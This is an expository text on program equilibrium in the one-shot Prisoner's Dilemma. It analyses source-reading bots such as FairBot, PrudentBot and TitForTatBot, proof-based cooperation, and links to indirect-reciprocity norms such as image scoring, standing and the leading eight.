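Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information cooperation requires. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and varied how much each program learned about its opponent from a signal. They define transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows which of the eight it faces.

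Each program also has a level of caution. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if, given its signal, there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. At 70% it defects, whereas a program with caution 0.5 would cooperate. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium when signals tend to mix up programs that behave alike.

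| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The change is abrupt. With caution 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47, and full cooperation became possible at 0.48. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. Simulated populations of these programs switched to full cooperation at the same thresholds. When the signals were based on similarity of code instead of behaviour, programs with caution 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07, but programs with caution 1 still needed 1.

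A program with caution 1 treats any remaining doubt as provocation, so it can cooperate only when opponents show everything. A less cautious program can cooperate on partial information, but it loses DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation, because a defector may send nearly the same signal as a cooperator.

These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on the assumption that certain proofs don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The experiment also fixed how much each program could see, so no program was refusing to show its code. If players could choose their signals, exploiters would pick ones that made them look like cooperators, and cautious programs would probably need to see more.

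## Programs that defect against third parties

A program that reads its opponent's full code can learn more than how the opponent will treat it, because the code also determines how the opponent would treat any other program, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and programs that nobody has submitted. DUPOC and the grounded simulator ignore this information, but other programs defect against an opponent because of how it would treat a third party.

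These programs get the information by probing. A probing program contains the source code of a third program. It gives that code to the opponent as if the third program were the other player, then runs the opponent, or searches for a proof about it, to find out which action it takes. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't run any other program's code, so probing with either one avoids the endless chain of simulations that occurs when two plain simulators run each other.

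The table lists five designs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how the first four play. Barasz and colleagues devised the fifth, PrudentBot, which the table shows with unlimited proof search.

| Program | Cooperates if the opponent | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | cooperates with CooperateBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
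| DBot | defects against DefectBot | defects | cooperates | defects |
| OBot | cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| EBot | defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulator called MirrorBot | defects | defects | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | provably cooperates with PrudentBot and provably defects against DefectBot | defects | defects | cooperates |

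### Copying how the opponent treats CooperateBot

TitForTatBot runs the opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the result. It is named after Axelrod's Tit for Tat, but it copies what the opponent would do to a harmless program instead of the opponent's last move. A program that takes 3 points from CooperateBot gets at most 0 from TitForTatBot, so TitForTatBot partly protects a program that can't protect itself.

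When two TitForTatBots meet, each runs the other against CooperateBot. The simulated copy runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot, which results in cooperation, so the copy cooperates and both players get 2. TitForTatBot also cooperates with DUPOC and CUPOD, since both cooperate with CooperateBot when their budgets are large. Among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched against one another, TitForTatBot reaches mutual cooperation with eight, counting its copy, while DUPOC does so with four.

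TitForTatBot never checks how its opponent will treat it, so any program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against TitForTatBot, such as OBot, gets 3 points from it. People also write such programs on purpose. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a contest between 21 programs that could read each other's source code. An entrant called Quinn submitted a program that cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against every other program. The tournament rules had included TitForTatBot's test as a sample entry, so Quinn could expect to meet programs that used it.

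Two TitForTatBots therefore cooperate but are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to Quinn's program and get 3 instead of 2.

Choosing a better stand-in than CooperateBot doesn't fully solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent. But JustBot, unlike FairBot, can be exploited. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond to what a program does and not to how its code is written, but a player may submit a program that isn't a modal agent.

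A probe is therefore a poor substitute for checking how the opponent will treat the program itself, but it can be a useful extra check, as it is in PrudentBot.

### Why FairBot can't recognise CooperateBot

FairBot is already safe, so it doesn't need a probe for protection. Barasz and colleagues wanted one because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points where it could have had 3. They looked for a program that would defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. (Whether taking that extra point is justified is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

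They found it "a bit clunky" for a program to refer to third parties and asked whether it could do without them. For modal agents, the answer is no. If a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts towards X, and X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

The proof relies on the fact that X's action against an opponent Z depends only on what is provable about the statement "Z cooperates with X". If Peano Arithmetic proves that this statement has the same truth value for two opponents, X must act the same way against both.

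1. FairBot cooperates with X only if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The two do cooperate, so there is such a proof.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so Peano Arithmetic can also prove that this proof exists. It follows from FairBot's code that FairBot cooperates with X, and Peano Arithmetic proves this too.
3. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so Peano Arithmetic proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
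4. The statement is therefore provable for both opponents, and X must treat them alike. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

In both cases, X can prove that its opponent cooperates. FairBot and CooperateBot differ only in how they respond to programs that defect, and X doesn't defect against FairBot. Letting X also reason about its own action doesn't help, since CIMCIC does this and still cooperates with CooperateBot.

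The theorem doesn't cover programs that compare texts. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against every other program does what Barasz and colleagues wanted, but it shares CliqueBot's weakness, because it would defect against a FairBot with an added comment.

### PrudentBot's two checks

PrudentBot makes two checks and cooperates only if both succeed:

- The cooperation check looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
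- The DefectBot check looks for a proof in the stronger system PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The DefectBot check detects programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot is one of these, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. FairBot passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. Oesterheld proved that PrudentBot and CIMCIC also cooperate with each other.

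The DefectBot check needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, which is an axiom of PA+1.

The same reasoning lets two PrudentBots cooperate:

1. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects against PrudentBot.
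2. PA+1 assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so in PA+1 it follows that Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
3. PrudentBot's cooperation check on DefectBot therefore fails, and PrudentBot defects. This is a proof in PA+1 that PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot check.
4. Peano Arithmetic can verify that PA+1 contains this proof. Only the cooperation check remains, so a proof that the copy cooperates would be enough to make PrudentBot cooperate. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation.

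If both checks used Peano Arithmetic, step 2 would fail and two PrudentBots would defect. Using PA+1 for both wouldn't help, because step 3 would then search for proofs in PA+1, and only a stronger system can prove that such a search finds nothing. The DefectBot check therefore has to use a stronger system than the cooperation check. Barasz and colleagues add that using a much stronger system for the DefectBot check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk, since its safety depends only on the cooperation check.

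A program can fail the DefectBot check because of a harmless feature rather than gullibility. The ε-grounded simulator cooperates with DefectBot in a small fraction ε of matches, only because it needs a way to end its chain of simulations. A PrudentBot that requires certain defection against DefectBot will defect against the grounded simulator, which then copies that defection except in that fraction of matches. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot earns 0.3 on average and the grounded simulator loses 0.1, although each could have earned 2. Oesterheld's looser version of PrudentBot, which requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot only at some minimum rate, cooperates with this simulator if that rate is 90% or lower.

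The check can also miss gullibility. Suppose a programmer adds a line to CooperateBot that makes it defect if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's. The new program passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with it, even though the new program would have cooperated with PrudentBot anyway. A DefectBot with an added comment would still take 3 points from the new program. One entrant in Mennen's tournament tried to test opponents against a disguised DefectBot, which makes this evasion harder.

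### TitForTatBot against PrudentBot

TitForTatBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with FairBot, but they defect against each other.

1. TitForTatBot runs PrudentBot's code against CooperateBot.
2. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check, so the simulated PrudentBot defects.
3. TitForTatBot copies this and defects.
4. PrudentBot can't prove that TitForTatBot cooperates, because it doesn't, so PrudentBot defects as well.

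Both get 0 in a needless conflict. TitForTatBot would defect against DefectBot, so it passes PrudentBot's check, and PrudentBot would cooperate if TitForTatBot did. The conflict is over how one of them would treat CooperateBot, which isn't in the match. Longer proofs can't help, and Duclaux and colleagues found the same outcome for a PrudentBot with a limited proof budget.

A program that exploits CooperateBot loses points against TitForTatBot. FairBot gets 2 points against each of them, while PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against TitForTatBot. PrudentBot therefore outscores FairBot only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

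An entrant in Mennen's tournament planned a program much like PrudentBot, with a DefectBot check that would have let it exploit CooperateBot. He removed the check because he expected "justicebots", which punish such exploitation, to defect against his program. When the results showed that three people had submitted CooperateBot, he thought he had probably been wrong.

One of those three had simulated the tournament beforehand, using strategies that people had proposed in the discussion. CooperateBot ranked fairly high because so many of those strategies tested whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. Testing opponents this way had therefore given people a reason to submit CooperateBot, and each one in the tournament increased what PrudentBot gained from its check.

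### Programs that fail their own test

OBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot, then against DefectBot, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates both times. When two OBots meet, each runs the other against DefectBot. The simulated OBot defects because DefectBot defects against CooperateBot. Each submitted OBot then defects because its opponent would have defected against DefectBot, and both get 0, even though nobody submitted DefectBot and OBot itself defects against it.

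A program can pass OBot's test only by cooperating with DefectBot, which means giving DefectBot 3 points and losing 1. Only three of the twelve programs in the comparison pass: CooperateBot and two programs that cooperate with everyone except one named opponent. DUPOC, CUPOD and CIMCIC defect against DefectBot, so OBot defects against them, and they defect against OBot.

OBot is worth considering even if it looks odd, because entry O in Mennen's tournament used its rule. Another entrant called that entry's triggers "very confused". Barasz and colleagues describe a similar program, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, though they write that one shouldn't expect to meet it naturally.

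DBot does the reverse of TrollBot and cooperates with opponents that defect against DefectBot. This rule keeps DBot from cooperating with gullible programs, but it also makes DBot cooperate with DefectBot, which defects against everyone, including its own copy. DBot loses a point in that game. Because DBot cooperates with DefectBot, two DBots defect against each other.

A program that judges opponents only by probes cooperates with its copy only if it would pass those probes itself. A programmer can check this before submitting the program. DBot and OBot both fail this check.

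EBot passes because it also checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, and defects if the opponent would cooperate. It cooperates with any other opponent that would cooperate with at least one of CooperateBot and MirrorBot. MirrorBot is the plain simulator, which copies whatever its opponent does to it.

EBot defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot. Without the MirrorBot probe, two EBots would therefore defect against each other. But EBot cooperates with MirrorBot, which defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. Each EBot's probe shows that the other would cooperate with MirrorBot, so both cooperate.

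The MirrorBot probe distinguishes a program that exploits only gullible opponents from one that exploits every opponent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with MirrorBot. MirrorBot copies PrudentBot's move against it, so a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. EBot therefore cooperates with PrudentBot, whereas TitForTatBot defects against it.

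EBot doesn't check how its opponent will treat EBot, and TitForTatBot exploits it. TitForTatBot defects because EBot would defect against CooperateBot. EBot cooperates because TitForTatBot would defect against DefectBot and cooperate with CooperateBot. TitForTatBot gets 3 and EBot gets −1.

The table shows how many points the program in each row gets from the program in each column.

| | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot |
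|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| **DBot** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **OBot** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **EBot** | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

In all six pairings of different programs in this table, one defects and the other cooperates. Retaliation clauses usually produce mutual defection, because a program that reads a threat against itself defects in return. These four programs never read what the opponent will do to them, so they don't respond to being punished. OBot collects the most points without reaching mutual cooperation with any of the four. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as EBot does, but because of its cooperation check, it gets 0 against TitForTatBot instead of −1.

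Barasz and colleagues show that no conduct towards third parties passes every probe. If two modal agents act differently against even one modal agent, some other modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A programmer can therefore only guess which probes opponents will use. Of the programs considered here, FairBot passes the most. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which satisfies TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot and PrudentBot, and fails only OBot's probe.

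### PrudentBot with a limited proof budget

Barasz and colleagues defined PrudentBot to search through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run it. They expected bounded versions of all their programs to behave the same way "with the right parameters". Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues defined a bounded version of PrudentBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, with each proof at most k characters long. It always halts, and it is as safe as the original because it still requires proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It is still unknown whether two copies of it cooperate with each other.

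The difficulty is the DefectBot check. A bounded PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. Its copy has to prove within k characters that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. As with CUPOD's failed searches, nobody knows whether a proof that a search through proofs of up to k characters failed can be that short.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out both cases, but by default they assume the proofs don't fit. The table is for large budgets and gives PrudentBot's points first and its opponent's second.

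| Opponent | If the proofs don't fit | If the proofs fit |
|---|---|---|
| Its copy | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| DUPOC | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| CIMCIC | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| EBot | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| CooperateBot | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| TitForTatBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| OBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the proofs don't fit within its bound, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including a copy of itself. EBot and CUPOD still cooperate with it, although both defect against DefectBot, and it takes 3 points from each. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with four of the fourteen. The conflicts with TitForTatBot and OBot remain either way.

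Two copies defect against each other needlessly. Each would defect against DefectBot, as the other requires, and each would cooperate with an opponent that passed both checks. They defect because neither can find a short enough proof of what the other would do against DefectBot.

The CooperateBot with one added line does better. It recognises DefectBot by comparing texts, so one short proof shows that it defects against DefectBot, and another shows that it cooperates with PrudentBot. The bounded PrudentBot therefore cooperates with this modified CooperateBot even if the proofs about failed searches don't fit. If they don't fit, two copies of the bounded PrudentBot are not in equilibrium, because a player could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by submitting the modified CooperateBot instead.

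Allowing much longer proofs in the DefectBot check than in the cooperation check might fix this, because a proof could then go through every string the copy's cooperation check examined. Copies should then cooperate again, and Barasz and colleagues may have had this kind of parameter choice in mind. But the DefectBot check's limit on proof length would have to grow exponentially with k, and a willing cooperator that searches for longer proofs could still fail the check.

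## When defecting against a third party is justified

OBot defects against any opponent that would defect against CooperateBot or DefectBot. TitForTatBot ignores how the opponent treats DefectBot, so it doesn't penalize a program for defecting against a defector. Biologists and economists also study whether such defection should be penalized, in research on indirect reciprocity, in which a person who helps a stranger later gets help from someone else who knows about it. Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for judging how people treat others.

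### Image scoring and standing

The simplest rule is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled with a donation game in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In each round, two players are picked at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can either lose c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or do nothing. (The Prisoner's Dilemma in the payoff table amounts to two such donations at once, with b = 3 and c = 1.) The donor's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing, whoever the recipient is. Each player helps only recipients whose score is at least that player's own threshold.

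Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players who took part in an average of 2.5 donations each per generation and left offspring in proportion to their points. After 166 generations, every player helped exactly those whose score was zero or higher. When offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy instead, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players replaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced the discriminating players, and defectors then returned and exploited the unconditional helpers.

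Image scoring harms the players who enforce it. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because Bob never helps anybody. Refusing lowers Alice's score, so Carol refuses to help Alice, and Carol's score falls too. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* calls a bad image under this rule contagious. The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein argued in 2001 that a self-interested player has no reason to look at the recipient's score, since refusing lowers the player's own score by the same amount whoever the recipient is.

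The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule without this flaw, called standing, in 1986. A player loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but keeps it after refusing someone in bad standing. According to *A tale of two defectors*, which compares the two rules mathematically, image scoring can't sustain cooperation once players make errors, but standing can. Standing requires more information, because an observer has to know the recipient's standing as well as what the donor did.

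### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched for stable rules, assuming that every player is either good or bad and that everyone agrees on who is which. A rule specifies whether a donor helps in each of four cases, since donor and recipient can each be good or bad. It also specifies the donor's new reputation after helping or refusing in each of those cases, which adds eight more choices. There are therefore 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. Only eight, known as the leading eight, both sustain a high level of cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies.

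The table shows what the eight have in common, as listed in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024).

| Donor | Recipient | Donor should | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | help | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | refuse | good in four rules, bad in four | good |
| Bad | Good | help | good | bad |
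| Bad | Bad | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |

Under all eight rules, a good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good. A good player who helps a bad one stays good under four of the rules and becomes bad under the other four.

Murase and Hilbe then dropped the assumption that everybody agrees. In their simulations, observers judge separately and sometimes make mistakes, and 2,080 rules compete. Cooperation rarely evolved when anyone could meet anyone, but it evolved reliably in populations divided into groups. In those populations, the most successful rule was L1, one of the leading eight. Under L1, helping always makes a player good, and refusing makes a player bad unless a good player refuses a bad one. Only good players can therefore punish without harming their own reputation.

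Most of this research concerns the donation game, in which only the donor acts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma both players act at once, so a player with a bad reputation may be cooperating while being punished. Nakamura and Ohtsuki (2014) asked how to judge someone who defects against such a player, and found twelve successful rules for games in which both players act. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) notes that few others have looked beyond the donation game.

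### What to leave off the record

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, asked which facts about a partner's past help sustain cooperation. In their model, strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma after each sees a few randomly chosen actions from the other's earlier games. A small share of players follow fixed habits, even when this lowers their payoff.

If players see only the partner's own actions, whether cooperation can last depends on whether defection gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, a player who defects only some of the time does best to defect against partners with clean records, who are the most likely to cooperate. A bad record then brings better treatment than a good one, and in the only equilibrium everyone defects. If defection gains more against a defector, cooperation can last, provided players see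 at least two of the partner's actions. In the payoff table used here, defection gains one point either way, which is the borderline between these cases.

If players also see what their partner's earlier opponents did, cooperation is possible if and only if a defector gains less than half of what a cooperating victim loses. The payoff table meets this condition, since the defector gains 1 and the victim loses 3.

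A record that shows only how a partner treated opponents who cooperated supports cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Punishing a defector never appears on this record, so it can't harm the punisher later. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) proposes a similar fix to image scoring, in which observers judge a donor only when the recipient has a good image and otherwise leave the donor's reputation unchanged.

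### Reading code instead of a record

A program that reads another program's code can see whom it would defect against, even if it has never defected. If nine people retaliate only against defectors and their town has none, they never refuse to help, so their records are clean even under image scoring, which counts every defection. If nine programs follow the same policy, their code shows that they would defect against DefectBot, whether or not anybody has submitted it. Counting every defection therefore does more harm when programs read code than when people read records.

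Code also makes standing easier to apply. Someone who hears about a refusal has to find out who the recipient was and whether the recipient deserved it. A program that tests how its opponent would treat DefectBot doesn't have to find out either, because it chose DefectBot itself. If it relies on proofs in a sound system, it also can't make the errors that undermine image scoring, although it may fail to find a proof.

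In the donation game, the recipient already has a reputation when the donor acts. Programs in a program game have no earlier reputations, so the judgements of two programs may depend on each other.

### Ten programs

Suppose nine reciprocators and DefectBot form a group in which every pair plays once. A reciprocator defects against programs with a bad mark and cooperates with all others. Under the first marking rule, a program gets a bad mark if its code would defect against any program in the group.

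1. DefectBot defects against everyone, so it gets a bad mark.
2. Reciprocators defect against programs with a bad mark, so all nine would defect against DefectBot.
3. All nine therefore get a bad mark too, and defect against one another.

The nine reciprocators form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and none of them cooperates. Every program gets 0.

Now suppose a program gets a bad mark only if it would defect against a program without one. A reciprocator never does this, so no reciprocator gets a bad mark. DefectBot does, because it defects against the reciprocators. All 36 pairs of reciprocators cooperate, and each reciprocator gets 16 points.

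The rule that counts every defection also rewards the wrong programs. If one of the reciprocators is replaced by CooperateBot, CooperateBot is the only program without a bad mark. The table shows each program's total over its nine matches.

| | Every defection counts | Justified defection is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight reciprocators | 2 | 16 |
| CooperateBot | 15 | 15 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 3 |

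If every defection counts as provocation, other programs cooperate with a program only if it lets DefectBot exploit it, and DefectBot outscores every reciprocator.

### Avoiding an infinite regress

The exemption defines bad marks in terms of other programs' bad marks. Only one assignment of marks fits the ten programs, but a program that tried to find it by simulation could loop forever. To judge program 1, program 2 has to determine which programs program 1 would defect against, and that depends on how program 1 judges program 2.

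Barasz and colleagues avoid this kind of circle by letting modal agents check only how their opponents treat simpler agents, apart from how the opponents act towards them. An agent of rank 0, such as CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot, looks at most at how its opponent acts towards it. An agent of rank 1 can also look at how the opponent treats particular agents of rank 0, and so on. Each check of this kind involves an agent of lower rank, so the checks eventually end. Barasz and colleagues compare this to the theory of types, in which Bertrand Russell arranged sets in levels to avoid paradoxes about sets that contain themselves.

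The exemption can be built up in the same way:

- At the lowest level, CooperateBot has no bad mark and DefectBot has one. Neither reads its opponent, so neither verdict depends on any other.
- At the next level, a program gets a bad mark for defecting against CooperateBot but not for defecting against DefectBot.
- At the level above that, defecting against a program that exploits CooperateBot is also exempt.

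One step is enough for the ten programs. Suppose each reciprocator cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with both it and CooperateBot. Such a program itself cooperates with CooperateBot, so it meets the second condition. Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation between copies, as it does for FairBot.

Ignoring how the opponent treats DefectBot also makes the proofs easier. These reciprocators only need to prove that a program cooperates, so they avoid the proofs about failed searches that cause trouble for the bounded PrudentBot.

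The drawback is that the test covers only the programs on its list. An opponent passes if it cooperates with CooperateBot and with the reciprocator itself, even if it defects against some more complicated program.

### Programs that cannot respond

The exemption above treats CooperateBot as an innocent victim, but Barasz and colleagues think a good program should defect against it. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote that rational players should be able to exploit bad play.

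Their argument uses the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this, so in effect the virus cooperates whatever you do. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot, and "cooperating" with it would mean going out and infecting your friends, which nobody thinks they owe the virus.

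Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they argue that many things, from viruses to governments, seem to pursue goals, and that almost any of them could play CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. They think people object to exploiting CooperateBot because they imagine it as a person.

They also point out two cases in which the argument would fail. If the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. And if you cared about viruses nearly as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that both exceptions apply far more to humans than to viruses.

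Philosophers had argued about the same issue earlier. David Gauthier proposed the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson wrote programs that could recognise each other's strategies and tested them in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that morality should be tested in single encounters, where cooperating brings no future gain. He saw no reason to cooperate with players who would cooperate anyway, so he introduced the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own.

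Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, illustrates the difference with two merchants. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only for customers who bargain for it.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered with an argument about populations. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and players who always defect exploit the unconditional cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, the defectors lose the players they exploit, just as a farmer might get rid of foxes by killing the rabbits in his fields.

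The payoff table suggests that defecting against a third party is rarely necessary. DefectBot gets 3 points from each CooperateBot and nothing from FairBots, while a FairBot gets 2 points from every program except DefectBot. DefectBot therefore outscores FairBot only when CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the other programs. CooperateBots can become that common because they score as well as FairBots when there are no defectors, so nothing stops them from spreading. Nowak and Sigmund saw a similar process in their cycles.

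Philipps objected to the conclusion itself. He wrote that applying the farmer's reasoning to people would mean eliminating the careless to reduce profiteers' income, or getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He thought a state that accepted such principles would have ceased to be a moral entity, and that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed.

The leading eight rules give little support for exploiting unconditional helpers. Under four of them, including L1, a player who helps everyone always has a good reputation, so a good player who refuses to help that player becomes bad. Under the other four, a good player who helps a bad one becomes bad, but becomes good again after helping someone good. None of the eight permits permanent defection against an unconditional helper, but PrudentBot always defects against CooperateBot. The comparison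 is imperfect because a program game is played once, so CooperateBot has no later round in which to recover its reputation.

Whether defecting against CooperateBot is justified depends largely on what it represents. If it stands for a virus, exploiting it harms nobody. If a person submitted it, that person loses a point. We can't tell from the payoffs whether this is wrong, since they already include everything each player cares about. We can only tell whether exploitation raises the exploiter's score, which depends on how many other programs would punish it.

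### Triggers that have nothing to do with wrongdoing

A program can also punish its opponent for features that harm nobody. The simplest example is an identity troll, which defects against one particular program and cooperates with every other. For any program X, there is a troll that gives X at most 0 but gives 3 to any other program that always defects. So no program is the best choice against every opponent.

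A player can escape an identity troll by adding a comment to its code, because its text no longer matches the text the troll looks for. Adding a comment doesn't work against a troll that responds to behaviour. Such a troll can be built from any difference in how two modal agents treat a third, such as when X cooperates with W and Y defects against it.

1. Write a program Z that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with W, using a strong enough system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on.
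2. X does cooperate with W, and the system can prove it, so Z cooperates with X.
3. Y defects against W. A sound system can't prove otherwise, so Z defects against Y.
4. If Z instead requires a proof that its opponent defects against W, it cooperates with Y and defects against X.

FairBot, for example, cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot defects against it. If Z rewards cooperation with CooperateBot, FairBot gets 2 points from Z and PrudentBot gets 0. If Z rewards defection against CooperateBot, FairBot gets 0 and PrudentBot gets 3. PrudentBot defects against this Z because Z would also cooperate with DefectBot.

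TrollBot uses DefectBot as W, so it punishes programs for defecting against DefectBot, which standing excuses. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, so a test that uses only those two programs can't tell it from a reciprocator. Adding FairBot to the test would distinguish them, because TrollBot defects against FairBot. JustBot uses FairBot as W, so it punishes TrollBot. Most people would probably find JustBot's trigger fair and TrollBot's perverse, but the two programs differ only in their choice of W.

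Barasz and colleagues therefore doubt that any modal agent is best in a simple sense. Luca Anderlini and David Canning reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s about programs that read each other's code. A weaker standard might be possible, such as one that ignores opponents that programs are unlikely to meet. Barasz and colleagues would count TrollBot and JustBot among those opponents but haven't found a formal way to exclude them.

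Trolls may be rare because trolling doesn't benefit the troll within a match. An identity troll that meets a DUPOC it names gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating. Trolling could benefit a player who has also entered DefectBot elsewhere, if TrollBot led others to cooperate with DefectBot. A FairBot rewritten to cooperate with DefectBot would gain 2 points from each TrollBot and lose 1 to each DefectBot, so the change would raise its score only if TrollBots were more than half as common as DefectBots.

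## How the triggers perform in tournaments and populations

No program scores best against every opponent, so a trigger's success depends on which other programs are present. For a fixed set of programs, researchers can work out the result of every pairing and then see which programs spread when higher scorers multiply faster. Duclaux and colleagues did this with CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot, using the payoff table from the first section. For large proof budgets, they proved the outcome of every pairing except DUPOC's matches with DBot and EBot, which depend on the unsolved question about the length of proofs.

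### Equilibria among eight programs

In this game, a player can submit one program or pick one at random with chosen probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 "extreme" equilibria, and all the others can be made by blending them. The 21 fall into three groups.

| Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff | What either player may submit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DUPOC |
| | | CooperateBot 2/3, DUPOC 1/3 |
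| | | TitForTatBot 2/3, DUPOC 1/3 |
| | | CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DUPOC 1/9 |
| 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 |
| 0 | 0 | DefectBot |
| | | DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 |

The two players don't have to choose the same option within a group, so the fully cooperative group contains 4 × 4 = 16 extreme equilibria. The group with no cooperation contains four, and the middle group has only one.

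DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9. This follows from what each program earns against the three programs that such equilibria contain.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or DUPOC | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
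| OBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| DBot or EBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Let c, t and d be the probabilities of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC in a mix. Each of the three earns 2 against the mix, so the mix is an equilibrium only if no other program earns more than 2 against it.

1. DefectBot earns 3c, so c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot earns 2c + 3t, so 2c + 3t can be at most 2.
3. Since c + t = (2c + 3t)/3 + c/3, these limits give c + t ≤ 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9.
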